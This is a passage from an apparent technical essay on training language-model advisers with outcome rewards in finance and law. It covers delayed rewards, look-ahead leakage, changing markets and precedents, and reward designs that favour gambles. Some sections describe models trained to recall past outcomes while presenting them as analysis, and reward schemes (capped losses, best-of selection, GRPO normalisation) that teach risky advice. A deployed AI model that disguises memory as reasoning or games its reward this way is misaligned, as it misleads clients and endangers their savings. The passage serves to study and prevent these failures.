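Answers also become outdated during the delay. *FutureWorld* stores rollouts until the event has happened, which works well for questions that resolve in days. After three years, however, the developer will probably have replaced the model. The reward would then apply to an answer that the new model might never write, about a market or a law that may have changed.

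Trainers can avoid the wait by shortening the horizon, replaying the past, or rewarding an interim signal.

### Shortening the horizon

Suppose a saver asks a model what to own for the next decade, and it recommends a retailer that is borrowing heavily to buy back its own shares. The price rises 6% in ten days while the index rises 1%, so the recommendation earns a reward of 5 points. Over the next ten years the debt hurts the company, and its shares return 1% a year against 7% for the index. The saver's $10,000 grows to about $11,000 instead of $19,700. The reward accurately measured the first ten days but missed the ten-year return she had asked about.

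Even when a good ten-year pick is also a good ten-day pick, its advantage is hard to detect over ten days. An advantage of 2 points a year is worth 0.08 points over ten trading days. If the yearly noise is 30 points, the ten-day noise is 6 points, so the pick beats the index in about 50.5% of ten-day periods. Training will respond much more strongly to whatever moves prices within two weeks than to this advantage.

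Changing the horizon can reverse which decisions look better. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, had six language models trade 56 large US stocks in replays of 2020, 2022 and most of 2026. Five trading days after a decision, the stocks the models sold had beaten an S&P 500 fund by 0.32% on average, and the stocks they bought by 0.18%. After 20 days, the purchases were slightly ahead, at 1.01% against 0.94%. Both gaps are small enough to be luck. The 20-day purchases look good only because the list contains companies that are large today, which is survivorship bias again.

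The 2020 crash is more worrying for clients. On average, Wang's agents had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak on 19 February, 14% at its low on 23 March, and only 42% at the end of June. A sale two weeks before the low would have earned a high ten-day reward because prices kept falling. But the market reached a new high by August, so a client who sold and was slow to buy back missed much of the recovery.

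### Replaying the past

A trainer can also show the model what was known on some past date, ask for advice, and look up what happened. This produces thousands of results in an afternoon, but it risks look-ahead leakage. A model's pretraining text runs up to a date called the knowledge cutoff and includes articles about what markets and courts did before then.

Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without giving it any data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relation. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For windows after the model's training cutoff, the correlation fell to 0.25, too low to distinguish from zero in that sample.

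Leakage does more harm in training than in testing. Suppose a question is dated January 2023, and three of four rollouts analyse company accounts while the fourth recalls that Nvidia's shares soared that year. The fourth gets the highest reward, so the update makes recall more likely. Over thousands of old questions, this would train the model to recall outcomes and present them as analysis. That habit would not help a client who asks about next year, because the model cannot recall outcomes that haven't happened yet.

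*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared the returns of five trading agents, all built on GPT-4o, before and after the model's training cutoff. It used two half-year periods with similar market gains, 13.8% in 2021 and 13.4% in 2024. The agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later period. The model's memory of the earlier period probably explains part of the drop, but the later period may also have been harder to trade despite the similar market gain. The five results are not independent, because all the agents used the same model.

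Their other experiments support the memory explanation. When they altered the news, prices or indicators given to the agents, 69% to 82% of the predictions stayed the same. They also trained two small models on 2020–2022 data for 30 large US companies. On the first half of 2022, which was part of the training period, accuracy rose from 52% to 72% for one model and from 55% to 77% for the other. On unseen data, both models' accuracy fell by about a fifth. This shows how a model can improve on past markets while getting worse at new ones, although the training did not use an outcome reward.

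Leakage can also come from the trainer's own program. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a stock after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. When the program matched headlines to prices by calendar date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. Many of those headlines had appeared after the market closed, so the program was trading at prices set before the news. When the program used the correct publication times and traded at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.07% per trade.

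The same kind of error occurs without language models. Swedroe's *Machine Learning Can't Pick Winning Funds* describes a 2023 study whose algorithms reportedly selected funds with an alpha of 2.4% a year. A later team traced the result to a coding error that gave the algorithms future information. Xia and colleagues surveyed 80 trading systems and found reports of a chronological data split for only 50.

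### Testing after the cutoff, or hiding the names

The most reliable way to prevent a model from recalling outcomes is to use only events after its knowledge cutoff, but this leaves few results. GPT-5.6 Luna's cutoff is February 2026, so Wang's data, which end on 11 November, contain about 17 separate ten-day periods after it. Claude Haiku 5.5, with a cutoff in June, has about nine. The data contain no one-year results for either model. The count starts again from each new model's cutoff, and results used for training are no longer a fair test.

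Hiding names and dates lets a trainer use older data. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, replaced the names of Chinese shares with labels such as "asset_0006" and dates with day numbers. They did the same in the results of every tool the models could use. The models received prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them, but no news or company accounts.

When one model could see company names, it justified buying Kweichow Moutai by calling it a "liquor leader", which it could not have learned from prices, but it cited only price patterns when the names were hidden. In another test, the model received a list of shares and no market data. It traded when the list showed real names and held cash when it showed labels instead. But when the model had market data, hiding the names hardly changed its returns, which were −2.1% with names and −1.8% without.

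To check the disguise, Zhu and colleagues asked ten models to identify the share and date in 200 samples. The best model included the right share in its five guesses 10% of the time, and no model identified both the share and the approximate date more than 1.5% of the time. These low rates are reassuring, but each sample covered only one share on one date. An agent that follows the same label for two years sees a much longer price history, which may be easier to recognise.

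In the main test, ten models traded members of the CSI 300 index from 1 January 2024 to 10 April 2026, a total of 548 trading days. Five beat the index, which rose 36.9%. Zhu and colleagues then split each return into three parts:

return = market part + style part + stock selection

The style part comes from traits that many shares have in common, such as high volatility or a recent price rise. Stock selection is what remains, and it is the closest of the three to skill. These are five of the ten models, with all figures in percentage points:

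| Model | Total | Stock selection | Style | Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +51.8 | +0.2 | +16.6 | +35.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +70.3 | −0.7 | +29.2 | +41.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | +36.9 | −14.9 | +11.8 | +40.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +23.4 | −38.5 | +23.6 | +38.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −23.7 | −77.8 | +22.0 | +32.1 |

The best model's return from selection was close to zero, and the other nine models lost money on selection. Wang found similar results in the US, where none of 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha and the average alpha was −2.3% a year. An excess-return reward subtracts only the market's return, so it would have credited several of these models for holding a popular investment style.

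Hiding names also removes information that an adviser needs. A client would expect the model to read the company's accounts, which are hard to disguise. In law, the facts of a well-known case can identify it without any names, and facts written by the court may reveal the result even if the model doesn't recognize the case.

Neither defence catches errors in the trainer's program. To find them, Wang replays a model's recorded answers in copies of the market where everything after a chosen day is random. If anything shown to the model up to that day changes, the program is leaking later data. The check caught all 48 leaks that Wang planted, as long as the model made a decision on the chosen day.

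### Interim signals

A trainer can also give the reward early, when something informative happens before the final result. A judge might refuse to dismiss the builder's claim, for example. To turn this into a number, the trainer needs a value estimate, which is a forecast of the final reward given everything that has happened so far. Each step then earns the change in the estimate:

| Event | Estimated chance of winning | Reward for the step |
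|---|---|---|
| The builder files his claim | 50% | |
| The judge refuses to dismiss it | 60% | +10 |
| The foreman testifies for him | 80% | +20 |
| The court rules for him | 100% | +20 |

The rewards add up to 50, the final result minus the first estimate. An error in an intermediate estimate moves credit from one step to another but leaves the total unchanged. But if the trainer stops at the judge's refusal, no later reward can cancel the error. If the builder's chance at that point was really 45%, the model earns +10 when it should have earned −5.

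Training programs also use later estimates to correct earlier ones, a method called temporal-difference learning:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (next estimate − old estimate)

With a step size of 0.1, this case raises the estimate after the foreman's testimony from 80% to 82%, and the estimate after the judge's refusal from 60% to 62%. Over many cases, credit for a win passes back from the ruling to the testimony, then to the refusal, and finally to the decision to sue. Errors pass back the same way, so if the program overrates helpful witnesses, it will eventually overrate every claim likely to have one.

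Using an estimate in place of the actual ruling removes luck from the reward but adds bias. If the builder's true chance of winning is 70%, a ruling scored 1 or 0 has a standard deviation of 0.46. A value estimate that is always 0.10 too high has no random error, but its bias remains however many cases are averaged. The luck in actual rulings averages out, so after about 21 independent cases their average typically has a smaller error than the estimate.

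The bias is hardest to remove if the model being trained also supplies the later forecast. Suppose it overestimates how often judges rule for small builders. Its March forecast and its revised June forecast will both be too high, so rewarding the first for agreeing with the second does not correct the error.

A share price is a better interim signal because other people set it. The best argument for a short horizon is that a price move over ten days reflects a change in traders' view of the company's whole future. But the move captures only the news that arrived in those ten days, and traders can be wrong, as they were about the retailer.

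Interim signals look less promising in law. Lera and colleagues found that forecasts of a lawsuit became no more certain as its record grew. Courts can also be slow to rule. U.S. Courts' *CJRA Appendix A* counts 9,593 motions that had been pending for more than six months on 31 March 2026.

### JPMorgan's twenty-year simulation

In July 2026, strategists at JPMorgan reported a test of eight agents built on OpenAI and Anthropic models. Each agent judged the state of the economy from growth and inflation, then divided money between stocks and bonds. According to NDTV Profit's *JPMorgan Builds AI Agents That Beat 60/40 Model in Backtests*, the strategists replayed the past two decades and compared the agents with a fixed portfolio of 60% stocks and 40% bonds. All eight had better risk-adjusted returns than the fixed portfolio, and the best earned 0.7 percentage points more a year. Inc. Russia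 reports that this agent had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, against 0.61 for the fixed portfolio, and that its largest fall was 19.8%, against 37%.

This test comes closer to the saver's question than a ten-day trade does, since it covers a long period and measures falls in value as well as returns. It shows that an agent can follow an allocation process through several crises, but not whether the agent would have done so well without knowing how those crises ended. The strategists warned against accepting "in-sample, overly confident answers of AI". *JPMorgan's AI beat the 60-40 in tests; advisors aren't worried* (Shaw, 2026) reports that the strategists could not rule out that the agents had in effect cheated.

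Remembering one crash could explain the agent's higher return. If the agent and the fixed portfolio had their worst falls in the same crisis, the agent kept 80% of its money while the fixed portfolio kept 63%. Spread over 20 years, that difference alone is worth about 1.2 percentage points a year, more than the agent's entire advantage. Hiding the dates might not help much, because the growth and inflation figures for 2008 or 2020 are easy to recognise.

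A forward test would remove the problem of memory, but it would take far too long to confirm the extra return. If the agent's yearly result typically differs from the fixed portfolio's by 4 points, an advantage of 0.7 points would take about 130 years to reach a t-statistic of 2. Lower volatility is much quicker to confirm, because if returns follow a bell curve, their standard deviation can be estimated to within about 10% from one year of daily prices. A retired client may also value a steadier portfolio more than an extra 0.7 points of return.

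## Changing markets and changing law

Replaying old outcomes works only if the advice that did well then would still do well now. Suppose shares in heavily indebted companies beat the index while interest rates were at 1%, then lagged it once rates reached 5%. A model trained on the low-rate years would recommend those shares to the 60-year-old saver, even though every reward was correct when the trainer computed it. This problem is called non-stationarity, which means that the relation between the facts known at decision time and the outcome changes over time.

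Markets and law can change because of outside events, such as a central bank's rate increase, a war or a new statute. Change can also come from the courts, when a judge retires or a higher court overrules a precedent. The advice itself can cause change if enough people act on the same recommendation.

### Economic shocks and overruled precedents

In *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025) forecast the returns of 17 US industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016. They compared a linear model fitted to the latest 64 months with a random forest fitted to all the data since 1987. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees and can learn much more complex patterns than a linear model. But in each of the period's three recessions, the linear model predicted better in more than half of the industries. Part of the difference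 could come from the type of model rather than the age of the data. However, in 1994, 1996 and 2003, a forest fitted to only the latest 64 months also beat the forest fitted to all the data in at least half of the industries.

A court ruling can change the law in a day. Under a 1984 precedent known as *Chevron*, US federal courts had to accept a government agency's reading of an unclear statute if the reading was reasonable. For forty years, it was therefore correct to advise a company that it could not win just by showing that its own reading was better than the agency's. On 28 June 2024, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* and told judges to decide for themselves what such statutes mean, which made that advice wrong. A trainer who checked the old rewards would find no errors, because each ruling was recorded correctly.

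Judges can also change their views while in office. Zhou and Müller (2022), in *The dynamics of ideology drift among U.S. Supreme Court justices*, used voting records to trace how individual justices' policy positions changed over time. A model that has learned how a justice votes can therefore become outdated before she retires.

### When advice changes the outcome

One saver's purchase hardly affects a share price, but thousands of savers following the same model's advice can move it. If traders learn that a certain kind of share tends to do well, they buy it sooner and pay more, which leaves less profit for the next buyer.

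The best-known evidence comes from *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016), which studied 97 characteristics that academic papers had linked to later returns. For each one, the paper simulated buying the fifth of shares predicted to return the most and betting against the fifth predicted to return the least.

| Period | Average monthly return |
|---|---|
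| The original study's sample | 0.582% |
| After the sample, before publication | 0.402% |
| After publication | 0.264% |

After allowing for differences between the characteristics, McLean and Pontiff estimated that returns had declined by 26% before publication and by 58% after it. The first figure is an upper limit on the effect of data mining, in which researchers publish patterns that partly reflect luck. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned from the papers. In support of this explanation, trading in the affected shares increased after publication, and returns fell less where the shares were risky or hard to trade.

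Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, give a good reason to doubt that publication is the main cause of the decline in returns. They searched 29,000 accounting ratios for any that had seemed to predict returns during the original studies' sample periods. After those periods ended, the ratios found by this blind search kept 51% of their original returns, and the published patterns kept 53%. If publication were the main cause, the published patterns should have faded faster. But the search also rediscovered many published themes, such as share issuance, so traders acting on the papers could have reduced the returns of both groups. The decline is well established, and it would mislead a trainer whatever its cause.

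AI advice may already have a similar effect. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) tested a strategy that buys shares after headlines GPT-4 rates as good news and bets against shares after bad news. Its annual Sharpe ratio was 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021, 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. They call this suggestive evidence that prices adjusted as more investors used language models. However, the largest drop came in 2022, and ChatGPT was only released on 30 November of that year. By Lo's formula, the 2024 ratio has a standard error of about 1.5, so the later drop could be due to chance.

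A popular adviser can also raise its own rewards for a while. Suppose a model tells 20,000 clients to put $1,000 each into a small company, and their $20 million lifts the price by 6% within a week. The five-day reward is 6 points, although nothing about the company has improved. When the buying stops, the price falls back, and the clients who bought last lose money. Training on these live outcomes would teach the model to recommend small, thinly traded shares, because its clients' buying moves their prices most. Replayed outcomes don't include this effect, since the model had no clients at the time.

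In law, widely followed advice could instead keep existing rules in place. Stiglitz warns that courts need cases that would probably lose under current law, because some of them persuade judges to change it. If accurate forecasts lead the plaintiffs in these cases to settle, the old rule survives because no one challenges it. He also points out that courts can limit how predictable they are, for example by choosing when to announce which judges will hear a case.

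### Predicting the Supreme Court over two centuries

In *A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court*, Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017) built a model to cope with a changing court. Their 2016 preprint explains that an earlier model assumed one fixed set of nine justices, so it could not make predictions for the years before 1994 or after 2005.

The new model predicted each term from 1816 to 2015 using only data from earlier terms, then added that term's decisions to its data. It was a random forest that gained five trees each term, and the program built a new forest whenever a justice joined or left. The inputs included how often each justice had voted to reverse the lower court and how often the justice had dissented. These figures changed with the justice's behaviour, so the model could adjust even when the court's membership stayed the same.

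Katz and colleagues' model predicted 70.2% of case outcomes and 71.9% of votes correctly. They compared it with simple rules that predict whichever result has been more common. For most of its history, the Court affirmed more decisions than it reversed, but in the 35 terms before the study it reversed 63% of them. A rule that counts every past case therefore still predicts "affirm", and only decades of unanimous reversals would change that prediction. A rule that counts only the last ten terms did much better, predicting 67.5% of cases correctly over the two centuries.

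The model beat the ten-term rule by only 2.7 percentage points, though the rule was hard to beat because the researchers chose ten terms with hindsight. The model's performance also dipped relative to the simple rules after John Roberts became Chief Justice in 2005, and the researchers could not tell whether the Court itself had changed. Testing forward in time fairly measures how well a model adapts to change without improving its ability to adapt.

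### How much history to use

Older outcomes help average out luck, but they come from conditions that may no longer hold. For investment advice, we can calculate the best balance between reducing luck and staying current in a simple case.

Suppose a type of advice, such as buying companies with rising earnings, has an edge, meaning its true average excess return per month. The edge falls by d points every month, and luck adds noise to each month's result with a standard deviation of s points. The trainer estimates the current edge by averaging the last n months. Luck contributes s²/n to the expected squared error. The average result is also about n/2 months old, so the estimate is too high by about d × n/2. Together:

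expected squared error = s²/n + (d × n/2)²

The first term shrinks as n grows and the second increases. The total is smallest where its derivative is zero:

−s²/n² + d² × n/2 = 0, so n³ = 2s²/d²

With s = 4 and d = 0.05, n³ is 12,800 and the best window is about 23 months. Luck adds 0.68 to the squared error and outdated data adds 0.34, for a total of 1.03. The typical error is the square root of that total, or about 1 point a month.

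A delay makes every result older. If outcomes arrive D months late, the squared error becomes s²/n + d² × (D + n/2)², and the best window satisfies:

n² × (D + n/2) = s²/d²

With a 12-month delay, the best window shrinks to about 18 months. Luck then contributes 0.91 to the squared error and outdated data contributes 1.08, so the typical error rises to about 1.4 points.

These errors are large compared with any plausible edge. The average pattern in McLean and Pontiff's study earned 0.58 percentage points a month at its best and 0.26 after publication. If the edge has just fallen to −0.2 points a month, the advice now loses money, but the average of the last 23 months will still be positive about two-thirds of the time. When it is, training will continue to reinforce the advice.

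A drift of 0.05 points a month is fast, since it would eliminate an edge of 0.58 points within a year. The average published pattern lost only about 0.0024 points a month, if it declined steadily from the end of the original sample to the middle of the period after publication. The noise in this table is still 4 points a month, roughly that of a list of five unrelated shares.

| Drift (points a month) | Best window (months) | Typical error | Typical error with a 12-month delay |
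|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 23 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 68 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| 0.0024 | 177 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

Even with the slowest drift and almost 15 years of data, the typical error is larger than the 0.26 points that remained after publication. Scoring more shares each month reduces the noise, but this helps less than it would in a stable market. Cutting the noise to a quarter of its level reduces the typical error by only about 60%.

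The best window also depends on whether the edge keeps drifting in one direction or moves up and down at random, which a trainer rarely knows in advance. If it moves at random by about 0.05 points each month, the changes partly cancel out, and the best window is about 139 months, with a typical error of about 0.5 points.

### Partial remedies

Ranking picks against each other on the same day, as GRPO does, cancels out market-wide movements but doesn't correct for a change in which shares do well. McLean and Pontiff's portfolios compared shares this way, and the portfolios' returns still fell by more than half. Comparing rollouts on the same lawsuit can't correct for an overruled precedent either.

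In the example above, giving recent outcomes more weight produces almost the same error as cutting off the data at a fixed date. If each month's weight halves about every eight months, the typical error is still about 1 point.

Capponi and colleagues tried a more flexible method, which repeatedly compares candidate models on past data and chooses both the type of model and the length of its history. (Jiang and colleagues instead froze their scoring model's coefficients in Alpha-R1.) They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in returns that a forecast explains, compared with always predicting zero. Their method reached an R² of 0.049, 14% better than the best fixed window, and raised a portfolio's monthly Sharpe ratio from 0.30 to 0.33. Its advantage was clearest in the 1990 recession, when the medium and long windows did worse than predicting zero, but it almost disappeared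 in 2008, with an R² of 0.041 against 0.039. They also proved that no method can guarantee an error below a limit that grows with the difference between past and present conditions.

Testing in several kinds of market can expose a weakness before clients rely on the advice. FINSABER's tests, for example, revealed agents that were too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones. But there are few periods to test. Capponi and colleagues' 27 years of forecasts contain only three recessions, and the next one may differ. Another country's market can provide an extra test, as US shares did for a Trade-R1 model trained on Chinese ones, though a global crisis can affect both markets at once.

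Finally, the adviser could warn a client that current conditions differ from those in its training data. Capponi and colleagues distinguish covariate shift, in which the facts look different but still lead to the same outcomes, from conditional shift, in which the same facts lead to different outcomes. A program that looks for unfamiliar facts detects covariate shift, which may not harm the client, but can miss conditional shift. The company's question about the agency would read the same in May and July 2024, although the correct answer had changed.

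The adviser is more likely to keep up with legal changes than with market changes, because courts and legislatures publish new rules. A model that looks up current law can find that *Chevron* no longer applies, and a trainer can remove the old cases that depended on it. Removing those cases leaves few outcomes to learn from until courts have decided enough cases under the new rule.

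## Why a gamble can earn more reward than prudent advice

Even if a trainer could see every outcome at once, in a market that never changed, an outcome reward could still train a model to recommend gambles. A gamble is an option whose spread of possible results is wider than prudent advice to this client would accept. Suppose the 60-year-old saver has two choices for the coming year. The prudent one is a certain gain of 5%. The gamble has a 30% chance of gaining 50% and a 70% chance of losing 20%, so its average return is:

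0.3 × 50 − 0.7 × 20 = +1%

### When the reward is simply the return

If the reward equals the return, training doesn't favour this gamble. The gamble earns more than the prudent answer by luck in 30% of individual comparisons, but over many questions it averages 1 point and the prudent answer averages 5.

Economists call such a reward risk-neutral because it depends only on the average result, not on the spread. If the chance of the 50% gain were 36%, the gamble would average +5.2% and training would favour it over the certain 5%, even though the saver would lose a fifth of her money 64% of the time.

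Sun and colleagues warn that rewarding profit alone can encourage a model to exploit volatility. They trained one version of their model only on excess returns and tested it on Chinese shares from July to October 2025:

| | Return | Sharpe ratio | Largest drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSI 300 index | 17.9% | 3.31 | 4.2% |
| Model before training | 32.6% | 2.79 | 9.8% |
| Model trained on returns only | 37.6% | 3.03 | 10.9% |

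The trained model had a higher return than the index, but also a lower Sharpe ratio and a much deeper drawdown. Most of that extra risk was already present before training. Training raised the model's Sharpe ratio and deepened its drawdown by no more than the untrained model's drawdown varied between runs. These results are therefore weak evidence that rewarding returns teaches a model to gamble.

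### Capping the penalty for losses

Now suppose the trainer limits the penalty for a loss to 5 points but leaves gains unlimited. The gamble's average reward becomes:

0.3 × 50 − 0.7 × 5 = +11.5

The prudent answer still earns 5, so training now favours the gamble, even though it still returns the saver only 1% on average. Any limit below about 14 points has this effect. A program that gives zero reward when a bankrupt company has no later price sets the limit at zero. The gamble then averages +15 if all its losses come from bankruptcies.

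Capping both gains and losses at 5 points removes the problem for this gamble, which then averages −2 points. A two-sided cap can still favour a strategy with frequent small gains and rare large losses, and so can the fixed scores that Iacovides and colleagues use.

Trainers often limit rewards to keep learning stable. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) describes how DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games, had every reward cut to between −1 and +1. A reward of 1,600 points in Ms. Pac-Man counted the same as a single point in Pong, so the program learned to collect rewards often instead of collecting large ones. The paper reports that cutting rewards sometimes led to quite different behaviour, and proposes instead rescaling the values the program learns from. Rescaling would be safe in the saver's case, because dividing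 every return by 50 leaves the prudent choice with five times the gamble's average reward.

A human adviser who shares a client's gains but not her losses has a similar incentive. Suppose the saver invests $100,000 and pays her adviser 20% of any profit. The adviser earns $1,000 from the prudent choice and an average of $3,000 from the gamble. After his fee, the saver gains $4,000 from the prudent choice but loses an average of $2,000 on the gamble. A model doesn't bear the saver's losses either, so they affect its training only through the penalty in the reward.

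### Rewarding only the best result

Gambles also do well when only the top result earns a prize. Suppose one adviser recommends the certain 5%, while ten others recommend gambles with the odds above, each on a different share with an independent result. The chance that all ten gambles fail is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. About 97% of the time, then, the prize goes to a gambler with a gain of 50%, although his advice averages only 1%.

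A longer contest corrects this slowly. The table assumes that the leaderboard ranks advisers by their average return per round:

| Rounds | Chance that one particular gambler beats the prudent adviser | Chance that at least one of ten does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 97% |
| 10 | 35% | 99% |
| 100 | 12% | 71% |
| 1,000 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

The prudent adviser does slightly worse over ten rounds than over one, because a gambler who wins four rounds out of ten beats an average of 5%. The results also depend on the gamblers choosing different shares. If all ten had recommended the same share, they would have won or lost together, and the prudent adviser would have come first in a single round 70% of the time.

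The same effect occurs when a trainer saves many checkpoints and keeps the one with the highest return. If one checkpoint gives prudent advice and ten recommend gambles on different shares, the trainer keeps a risky checkpoint 97% of the time. In a second test on a later period, the prudent checkpoint would beat the chosen one 70% of the time. Among equally good checkpoints, luck lifts the best result above the average, and doubling the spread of results doubles that gap without improving the advice.

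At every update, some training methods keep only the highest-reward rollout of several and train the model to imitate it. If four of eight rollouts are prudent and four gamble on different shares, the method keeps a gamble 76% of the time. The updated model will then gamble more often, which makes a gamble even more likely to earn the highest reward.

### Tournaments between fund managers

Mutual funds compete in a similar way. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024) explains that new investment tends to flow to the funds that perform best in a calendar year, and that moving up a place attracts more money near the top of the rankings than near the bottom. A manager who is 10 points behind the leader in June can't catch up by taking a certain gain of 5%, but the gamble gives him a 30% chance of doing so. If it fails, his already poor ranking gets only slightly worse.

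Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, looked for this behaviour in 334 growth-oriented funds from 1976 to 1991. Funds that were losing at mid-year increased their volatility over the rest of the year more than winning funds did. The effect became stronger as the industry grew and investors paid more attention to performance, as we would expect if competition for new money caused it.

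It is harder to say whether language models take more risk when they know they are in a contest. Grok 4.20's winning result in Alpha Arena came in a round where it knew its rivals' performance, according to Business Standard, but a single two-week result is weak evidence.

### Forecasting contests reward exaggeration

A forecaster can gamble by exaggerating a probability. Proper scoring rules for probability forecasts, such as the Brier score, discourage this because a forecaster's expected score is best when she reports her true belief. But Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, showed that a forecaster who also wants to beat someone else should typically report a probability closer to 0 or 1 than she believes. Even a well-calibrated forecaster can therefore look overconfident.

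We can apply an example from *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) to the builder's claim. One forecaster believes the builder has an 80% chance of winning, and her rival reports 90%. The prize goes to the forecaster with the better Brier score.

| Her report | Her expected Brier score (lower is better) | Her estimated chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|
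| 80%, her true belief | 0.16 | 20% |
| 95% | 0.18 | 80% |

If she is honest, she beats her rival only when the builder loses. By exaggerating, she worsens her expected score but quadruples her chance of winning the prize. This happens in real contests too. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 competition on the data-science site Kaggle to predict college basketball results, said he had modelled what his competitors were likely to submit. He then searched for the forecasts most likely to win a prize.

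Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, proved that forecasting contests don't always reward honesty, even when they have many events. In their example, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event and the others know nothing, so they report 50%. With 32 or more events, if the true probabilities are 90%, the informed forecaster does better by reporting 70%, because this protects her lead from bad luck. A forecaster who is behind has an incentive to exaggerate instead and hope for a lucky run. They also found that two forecasters stay approximately honest when they are unsure of each other's ability and both have a chance of winning.

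The winner of a prediction tournament may not be especially skilled, even if every entrant is honest. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated large tournaments and found that the winner was less likely to be among the few best forecasters than one would intuitively expect.

### A lottery that rewards honesty

Witkowski and colleagues' remedy is to choose the winner by a lottery in which better scores buy a better chance:

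chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

Here n is the number of forecasters, and each score is 1 minus the squared error of the forecast. The forecaster who believes the chance is 80% now has a 50.5% chance of winning the prize by reporting 80%, and a 49.4% chance by reporting 95%. Honesty is the better strategy, but a single lottery chooses between the two forecasters almost at random.

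When there are many events, the organiser can run a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, the chance that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches 100% as the number of events grows. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, note that the lotteries need many more events than an ordinary contest does, and that no significant competition they know of has used them. They propose scoring forecasters against a combination of the most accurate participants' forecasts instead of against the outcomes. Under this method, a forecaster who gave a 6% chance to an event whose true chance was 5% still scores well if it happens.

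In their tests on real forecasting data, this method predicted forecasters' later performance better than ordinary scoring did, but they don't directly prove that it makes honesty the best strategy. The method also assumes that forecasters' errors are independent, so it would probably work less well on rollouts from one model, which tend to make the same mistakes.

### When GRPO acts like a contest

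GRPO begins much as the lottery does, by subtracting the group's average from each reward. This doesn't favour gambles, because it leaves the gap between the average rewards for gambles and prudent advice unchanged. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which can favour gambles. Witkowski and colleagues explain that dividing each forecaster's score by the total would spoil the incentive to be honest, because the total depends on the outcome, as the standard deviation in GRPO also does.

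When seven of eight rollouts in a group recommend the certain 5% and one recommends a gamble, the gamble's average advantage depends only on its chance of beating 5%. Its advantage is about +2.6 if it beats 5%, whether it gains 6% or 50%, and about −2.6 if it does worse, whether it loses 1% or 90%.

The saver's gamble wins just 30% of the time, so GRPO discourages it. But GRPO favours another investment, with a 70% chance of gaining 10% and a 30% chance of losing 20%, because it beats the certain 5% in 70% of groups. Its average return is also only +1%, so training would favour the prudent answer if GRPO didn't divide by the group's standard deviation. The bias towards the gamble is weaker when returns within a group vary more. The same division caused the overconfident forecasts that Bereket and Leskovec found.

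### Why a good average can ruin a typical client

Suppose the saver can repeat an even bet that either gains 60% or loses 50% of whatever she puts in. The average return is +5% a round, the same as the prudent choice, so a reward equal to the return treats the two as equally good. But if she reinvests everything, one win and one loss turn $1,000 into $1,600 and then $800. Her typical growth per round is:

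√(1.6 × 0.5) − 1 ≈ −11%

The table shows what happens to $1,000 over 20 rounds. "Typical" means the median, so half of clients would end with at least that much and half with that much or less.

| Choice | Average return per round | Typical growth per round | Average final wealth | Typical final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain +5% | +5% | +5% | $2,653 | $2,653 |
| 30% chance of +50%, 70% chance of −20% | +1% | −3.4% | $1,220 | $501 |
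| Even chance of +60% or −50% | +5% | −11% | $2,653 | $107 |

If many clients made the even bet independently, about 2% of them would end up with two-thirds of all the money. Only a quarter would have more than they started with.

A trainer who scores each round separately will miss this. The rewards of +60 and −50 average +5, but the saver has less money to invest after a loss, so a later gain of the same percentage is worth fewer dollars. The average would be accurate if she bet a fixed $1,000 each time and had other money to replace what she lost. Scoring the logarithm of her wealth would account for reinvesting.

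The share of her savings she bets each round also matters. Betting everything can ruin her, but if she bets only 10%, her total wealth rises by 6% or falls by 5%, and its typical growth is about 0.35% a round.

### When a client should take more risk

Risk-neutral advice may be right for a client with many small investments. Suppose a wealthy client divides her money equally among 100 independent investments, each with a 40% chance of gaining 50% and a 60% chance of losing 20%. Each returns 8% on average. She has about an 82% chance of beating the certain 5%, and only about a 1% chance of losing money overall. A retired client who put everything into one of these investments would have a 60% chance of losing a fifth of his savings. A reward that gives good training for advising the wealthy client therefore gives bad training for advising the retired one. Real investments tend to fall together,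 so owning 100 of them protects the wealthy client less than this calculation suggests.

A developer could train models with different attitudes to risk for different clients. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to follow two chosen risk preferences, one nearly risk-neutral and one more cautious. On new sets of choices, the cautious version's measured risk aversion was 0.00456, close to the target of 0.0045. But choosing between options in a test is easier than working out how much risk a real client can bear.

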